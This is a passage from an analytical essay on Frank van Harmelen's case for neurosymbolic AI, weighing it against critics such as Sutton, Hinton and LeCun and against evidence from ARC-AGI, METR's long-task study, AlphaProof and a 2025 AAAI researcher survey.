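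Some methods that rely on chance are extremely reliable. Encryption software needs large prime numbers and commonly tests candidates with random trials. A number that is not prime passes a single trial of the standard test at most a quarter of the time, so it passes twenty independent trials less than once in a trillion times.

A better version of van Harmelen's argument would rest on the difference between that test and an LLM. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how often the test can be wrong, and its trials are independent. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for an LLM on open-ended tasks, and asking it the same question twenty times may produce the same wrong answer each time. Its reliability is therefore hard to guarantee in advance, though people can still measure and improve it.

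Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services took that approach at the November seminar. He proposed measuring the soundness of neurosymbolic systems in "nines", as computing companies do for the availability of their services. Five nines would mean the system is sound 99.999% of the time. The number of nines an agent needs would then depend on the action.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. An agent that notices and undoes its mistakes can do far better, but some mistakes are irreversible. Van Harmelen's practical conclusion therefore holds even if the errors are not inherent, as long as they are too frequent today for the damage they can do. His conclusion also allows for agents that ask a person to confirm each irreversible step, such as a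 bank transfer.

His own remedy is to constrain the network. A reasoning layer can enforce a ban on a drug in pregnancy, but an invented date or a payment to the wrong person may not break any rule. Other rules are hard to write down. In the 2025 podcast, quoted in VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), he said that making shared norms of responsible behaviour concrete for a computer had "proved quite elusive". He thought this was perhaps the hardest of the four research challenges at his Hybrid Intelligence Centre, which studies cooperation between people and AI. The others are collaboration, adaptation and explainability.

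### LLMs as builders of symbolic models

LLMs also help with a long-standing problem in symbolic AI, the effort it takes to write knowledge down. Van Harmelen told Fill and colleagues that generative AI can extract a "version zero" of a conceptual model from a collection of texts. A conceptual model lists the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. Experts used to build one from documents and interviews, but now they could start by correcting a draft. How much work this saves depends on the draft's errors, and some, such as a missing relation, are easy to overlook.

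Participants in the November seminar listed further combinations. An LLM can hand some reasoning steps to a symbolic program, a symbolic checker can return errors to the LLM for another attempt, and a symbolic program can generate training examples for the LLM. The robotics group was less enthusiastic about the checking loop, which some people call "prompt and pray". Its members found that LLMs plan a robot's actions impressively "until they do not", and they wanted safety built into the design and monitored while the robot runs.

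Van Harmelen has also added an argument about collaboration. He told Fill and colleagues that people can only work with an agent if both share a "conceptual space", and that neural networks don't offer one because people can communicate only with their output. This is hard to reconcile with his own constant use of Gemini. An LLM can define "customer" and adopt a different definition when a user asks. But the user can't be sure that it will apply the definition consistently in the next hundred cases, whereas a written model with fixed rules lets both sides check this.

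Van Harmelen has returned to loose coupling as a way to structure combined systems, after doubting it in the 2022 preface. The March 2026 keynote was about building systems from "loosely coupled components" arranged in repeatable design patterns. An LLM that calls a calculator or a route planner fits that description well, and engineers can replace either part without retraining the other. Four months earlier, the seminar participants had looked further ahead, to logic and causality becoming part of the training itself. The two positions are compatible if loose coupling is only the design for now, but neither the abstract nor the seminar report contains a measurement favouring either.

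### What counts as neurosymbolic

In 2024 van Harmelen gave the first webinar of the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*. His group's news page dates it to 5 April and gives the title as "neuro-symbol ≠ neuro-semantic", while *NAI Webinar Series* (2024), a notice by fsoffietti dated 9 May, gives it as "The K in 'neuro-symbolic' stands for 'knowledge'". Both titles separate symbols from knowledge. By the standard of his 2019 keynote, words are only labels until agreed rules determine what can be inferred from them, so an LLM would not be neurosymbolic merely because it reads and writes symbols.

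Participants in the November 2025 seminar took a more generous view. They planned an article for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, around four principles: reasoning, assurances, interfacability and learning (RAIL). An LLM connected to a route planner illustrates them. The LLM has learned from text, and the planner reasons about the map. The interface between them is a request in a fixed format. The planner provides an assurance that its route is the shortest on the map, but this doesn't cover whether the LLM requested the right destination.

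The planned article treats combining learning and reasoning as a spectrum. It covers AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, the geometry program AlphaGeometry, networks with built-in physics, and LLMs with tools. Engineers could then choose how far to move along each of the four axes.

A working group that included van Harmelen also lowered the amount of logic required, writing that "a little logic goes a long way." Its example was OpenAI's option to force a model's output into JSON, a standard data format. Such a constraint can guarantee that the field for a patient's age contains a number, but not that the number is correct. The group suggested that pointing out the neurosymbolic parts of existing systems might be more productive than looking for entirely new applications.

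This makes the thesis that AI needs both families hard to refute. If every successful system with a search program, a tool or an output format counts as neurosymbolic, almost any success will support the thesis. The outline even refers to systems that share "some/all" of the principles, and a purely neural network already has one of them, learning. AlphaGo counts as a success for the combination under RAIL, although van Harmelen had used it as an example of how badly neural systems explain themselves.

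Other researchers disagree about which systems count as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, accept that the field is a "broad church". Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system only if symbolic structures "with well-defined semantics" take a direct part in learning or inference. An LLM with a route planner could meet this definition because the links on the map have a fixed meaning, but an LLM that only reads more text before it answers would not.

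Van Harmelen's side can reply that the broad reading predates ChatGPT, since he and ten Teije had already classed AlphaGo as a combined system in 2019. They can also say that a spectrum lets researchers test whether a system improves as it uses more explicit reasoning. Adding reasoning should mean that the system needs fewer examples or breaks fewer rules, and removing it should make the system worse. The opposite result would count against the thesis however one defines a combined system.

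To make such predictions, the field needs the theory he has been asking for since 2022. In the July 2025 seminar report, he, ten Teije and Cogan Shimizu say it should derive a system's properties from its parts and how they are connected, and help engineers choose a design. They rate six existing approaches against these and other requirements, and none meets them all. In their assessment, van Harmelen's own design patterns describe many systems and show how parts combine, but don't predict properties or guide design.

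The outline for the RAIL article makes one claim that evidence could refute, which is that neural networks and language models "must be complemented by symbolic algorithms" where stakes are high and data scarce. A purely neural system that worked reliably in such a field would be a counterexample. A fair test would require both sides to agree beforehand on what "purely neural" means. Van Harmelen and his two co-authors list whether LLMs are "inherently neurosymbolic" as an open question. If LLMs are inherently neurosymbolic, none of them could serve as the counterexample.

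## The critics and the record of recent AI systems

Most critics of neurosymbolic AI argue against the idea in general, without naming van Harmelen. He came closest to the dispute through the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, where he edited and later reviewed a position paper by Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh. The paper, *On the relevance of logic for AI*, answers some of the critics.

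### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building what people know about a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, while a team of experts can write down only about ten times as much in ten years as in one.

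Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and they lost to statistical methods that used far more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation increases. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Van Harmelen holds nearly the opposite view, that a system doesn't need to learn what people already know.

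Sutton, however, criticizes hand-built knowledge, which is not the same as symbols. A chess program that searches through explicit moves according to exact rules uses a symbolic technique. Sutton counts Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a win for search over human understanding of chess. Van Harmelen's group calls the machine knowledge-driven because its makers had encoded chess knowledge in it. Both descriptions are accurate. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". These are assumptions that people build in, such as that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture.

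In all four of Sutton's fields, developers could collect more data or generate more games. Van Harmelen's argument is strongest where they can't, as with rare diseases, because more computing power won't produce more patients. Sutton's lesson is also about which method performs best in the long run, whereas a hospital that bans a drug in pregnancy needs its system to follow the ban today, even if that doesn't improve the system's average accuracy.

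Supporters of ever larger LLMs often cite the essay, but Sutton is less enthusiastic about them. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because training on the internet allowed enormous scaling but the internet is finite. He added that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that they have conflicted only in practice.

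He is still skeptical of neurosymbolic AI. He told *Nature*, in a feature that *Scientific American* reprinted as "Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?", that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

Still, Sutton and van Harmelen agree on some of the faults of current AI. Sutton told Patel that LLMs mimic people, who have a model of the world, but do not build one themselves. This is close to the first step of van Harmelen's Vienna argument, and the Othello experiment counts against both. Both men also complain that today's systems do not keep learning while people use them. Van Harmelen's remedy is to supply explicit knowledge, whereas Sutton wants the system to act, see what happens and correct itself.

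### Hinton's case against symbols in the head

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, objects to the symbols themselves. In an earlier version of his paper, Belle quotes Hinton as saying that working on symbols is like funding research on gasoline engines. Belle also quotes a 2023 interview in which Hinton argued that crows have no language, yet solve puzzles by "changing the strengths of connections between neurons in their brain". Hinton concludes that an artificial network must be able to learn complicated things in the same way.

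On this view, symbols exist only at the mind's input and output. According to *Whether language evolved with the brain or the brain evolved with language*, Jc042's (2024) notes on one of Hinton's talks, the brain turns incoming words into vectors (lists of numbers, here the activity of many neurons) and turns vectors back into words only when it needs to produce some. Hinton's example was machine translation around 2014, when researchers began to use networks that turned an English sentence into vectors and produced a French one from them, with no logical language in between.

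The crows show that a brain can solve some difficult problems without strings of symbols, but not that every problem is like that, or that symbols would not help. Belle argues along these lines that artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, and that evolution may have built structure into a crow's brain that an untrained network lacks. Belle adds that nobody fully understands how a bird's neurons are wired, so the bird's success is a poor guide to what an artificial network will do. Belle also points to aeroplanes, which engineers built from the principles of aerodynamics, without feathers. People did arithmetic and built calculators long before they knew much about neurons, and Belle asks what would have happened if they had instead built replicas of brains, hoping these could work out taxes.

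Van Harmelen's most important reply is that symbolic AI is a way to write down what a system knows and work out what follows from it, and was never a theory of the brain. But he goes too far when he says its proponents never explicitly claimed that the mind contains symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, argued in the 1970s that manipulating symbols is necessary for general intelligence, in people as well as machines.

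Van Harmelen can only partly use this reply, because his Vienna argument starts from a claim about how thinking works. Hinton could accept that thinking needs internal representations but argue that they are vectors.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has a more technical objection. According to Scientific American, he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One reason to think so is that training works by small adjustments, and a rule that is simply true or false gives no hint which small adjustment would help. Belle describes one way round this, fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. The value of "α and β" is then the smaller of the two:

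α ∧ β = min(α, β)

If a network gives "this is a queen" the value 0.6 and "she is wearing a crown" the value 0.4, the combined statement has the value 0.4. Training can raise the combined value a little by raising the second value, so the rule now gives a direction for adjusting the network.

Fuzzy logic gives up some of the exactness of ordinary logic. It normally gives "not α" the value 1 − α, so when α is 0.5, the contradiction "α and not α" also has the value 0.5, while in ordinary logic it is always false. LeCun's objection therefore points to something combined systems may have to give up during training, but it does not rule them out.

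### Van Harmelen's review

The earlier version of Belle's paper took many of the views it criticized from Twitter. Van Harmelen was the responsible editor when the journal asked Belle for a major revision. In its summary of the reviews, the journal objected to the use of tweets as the main evidence for what machine-learning researchers think, and to personal attacks. In his reply to the reviewers, *Responses misunderstandings paper v2* (2024), Belle agreed to remove every tweet and the passages about Hinton.

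In their place he discusses a published article by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Sejnowski points out that schoolchildren need years to master simple arithmetic because they use brain systems that did not evolve for logic. He takes their ability to learn it at all as proof that large networks could learn to plan and reason. Belle notes that Sejnowski also thinks a hybrid solution is possible.

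Van Harmelen then reviewed the new version under his own name. He wrote that the paper was "no longer a pamphlet" and now met academic standards. He thought that people working in neurosymbolic AI would find little new in it, since others had made many of the arguments, but that it might help newcomers such as first-year PhD students. He left it to the editors-in-chief to decide whether a mixture of survey, agenda and polemic belonged in the journal.

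His verdict is fair. Belle shows that several objections to logic rest on a narrow idea of logic. This removes some reasons for rejecting neurosymbolic AI, but it doesn't show that neurosymbolic AI works better. Evidence for that has to come from how actual systems perform.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

Van Harmelen's claim that neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data has become harder to defend. One test of this claim is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing solutions helps little.

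Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 had scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

The early scores on the puzzles did not show a permanent limit of neural networks. The puzzles also test learning from few examples, another ability that van Harmelen found missing in 2019. But OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so the model had seen the format before, even though the test puzzles were new.

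The gap of almost 12 points between o3's two scores fits Sutton's lesson, since the extra points came from extra computation. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning in words, much as AlphaGo searched through moves. If he was right, van Harmelen's side could count the search as a symbolic component. But OpenAI had not published how the model worked, and the scores alone do not show whether it searched this way.

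Combined systems have also done well at learning from few examples. Jiayuan Mao, who did her doctorate at MIT, built a system in which a neural network recognizes objects and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. Her system needs a tenth of that, and with 7,000 examples it reaches 92%.

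This is the effect van Harmelen predicted, but the questions were about balls and cubes, whose relations are easy to define. We also can't infer from Mao's figures how a model like o3 would do, because it has already been trained on a vast amount of other material when it starts a new task. Broad earlier training, like explicit rules, can reduce the number of examples a system needs.

### Reliability on long tasks

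The charge of unreliability has held up better. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organization METR tested AI agents on tasks, most of them in software, and compared the results with the time skilled people needed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person around 50 minutes. It reached 80% only on tasks several times shorter. Even that rate falls short of 90%, the first of the "nines" that Byron Cook proposed as a measure.

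Kwa and colleagues also found that the length of task the best models succeed at half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that unreliability is a fixed property of the algorithms, and later models have managed much longer tasks. But a program could score most of the tasks in the study, which is not true of much real work.

Some failures are also easy to catch. An agent that writes code can run the code against tests, so a conventional program catches some of the agent's errors.

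### Proofs that a computer checked

Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof writes its mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a conventional program check every step and catch every mistake. In *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company reported that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. These included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them.

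AlphaProof's network proposed proof steps, and a search program tried combinations of them. Lean only checked the steps, rejecting any that did not follow from what came before by fixed rules of logic. The developers also used each proof that Lean accepted to improve the network.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how this works. Write the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), and twice a whole number is even by definition. Lean can confirm each step. If someone writes 2mn in place of 2(m + n), Lean rejects the step, however convincing the surrounding text is.

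An unreliable network can therefore produce a reliable result. A model that gets one step in a hundred wrong will make about ten mistakes in a 1,000-step proof, and a single mistake can ruin the proof. With a checker, the model has to redo the wrong steps, which takes time but keeps the mistakes out of the finished proof. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, because Lean can only check the proof against the statement as written.

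Van Harmelen's side can point out that explicit rules turned a network's output into proofs that mathematicians can trust. People have also written down a large body of known mathematics in Lean's library, Mathlib, which is the kind of explicit knowledge he wants AI to use. AlphaProof counts as a neurosymbolic system under the broad RAIL principles.

The critics can point out that AlphaProof learned to find proofs by practising on millions of problems, without hand-written rules for solving them, which fits Sutton's lesson. It also fits Hinton's view, since the symbols are in the written proof and the checker, and the network that proposed the steps can still work with vectors inside. AlphaProof's success supports using symbols to check a network's work, but it is not evidence that a network needs symbols inside it to think.

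Sutton himself thinks success in mathematics proves little about the rest of the world. In the Sequoia Capital conversation he grouped it with Go, because people already know the rules of both. Lean determines how each step changes the state of a proof, just as the rules of Go determine what each move does to the board. He thinks AI lacks a system that learns such rules for itself and then plans with them.

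The same limit applies to van Harmelen's medical examples. A checker can confirm that a treatment plan breaks no rule about pregnancy, but it can't confirm that the patient will recover, because no program contains the complete rules of the human body.

### What AI researchers expected

Many AI researchers agree with van Harmelen that neural networks are not enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range of human abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language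 models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" when asked separately whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The survey also asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, and 38.2% said 25% or less. Scientific American describes this as a majority who think AI will need "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI. But only about 55% of the sample chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so that majority is roughly 160 people, or a third of the sample. Of everyone who answered those questions, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they were probably more favourable to symbolic methods than the rest of the sample.

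It is also unclear what "half symbolic" means. AlphaProof could count as largely neural based on what proposed the steps, or as entirely symbolic based on what checked them, so respondents who chose the same number may have had quite different systems in mind. Most respondents (76.9%) rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important. But only 37.4% thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and such guarantees are one of van Harmelen's main reasons for wanting symbols.

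A survey like this can show that his position is common among researchers but not that it is true, and AI systems have changed a great deal since these researchers answered. Their agreement is also unlikely to persuade Sutton, whose essay argues that researchers have repeatedly preferred to build in human knowledge and that this preference has often misled them.
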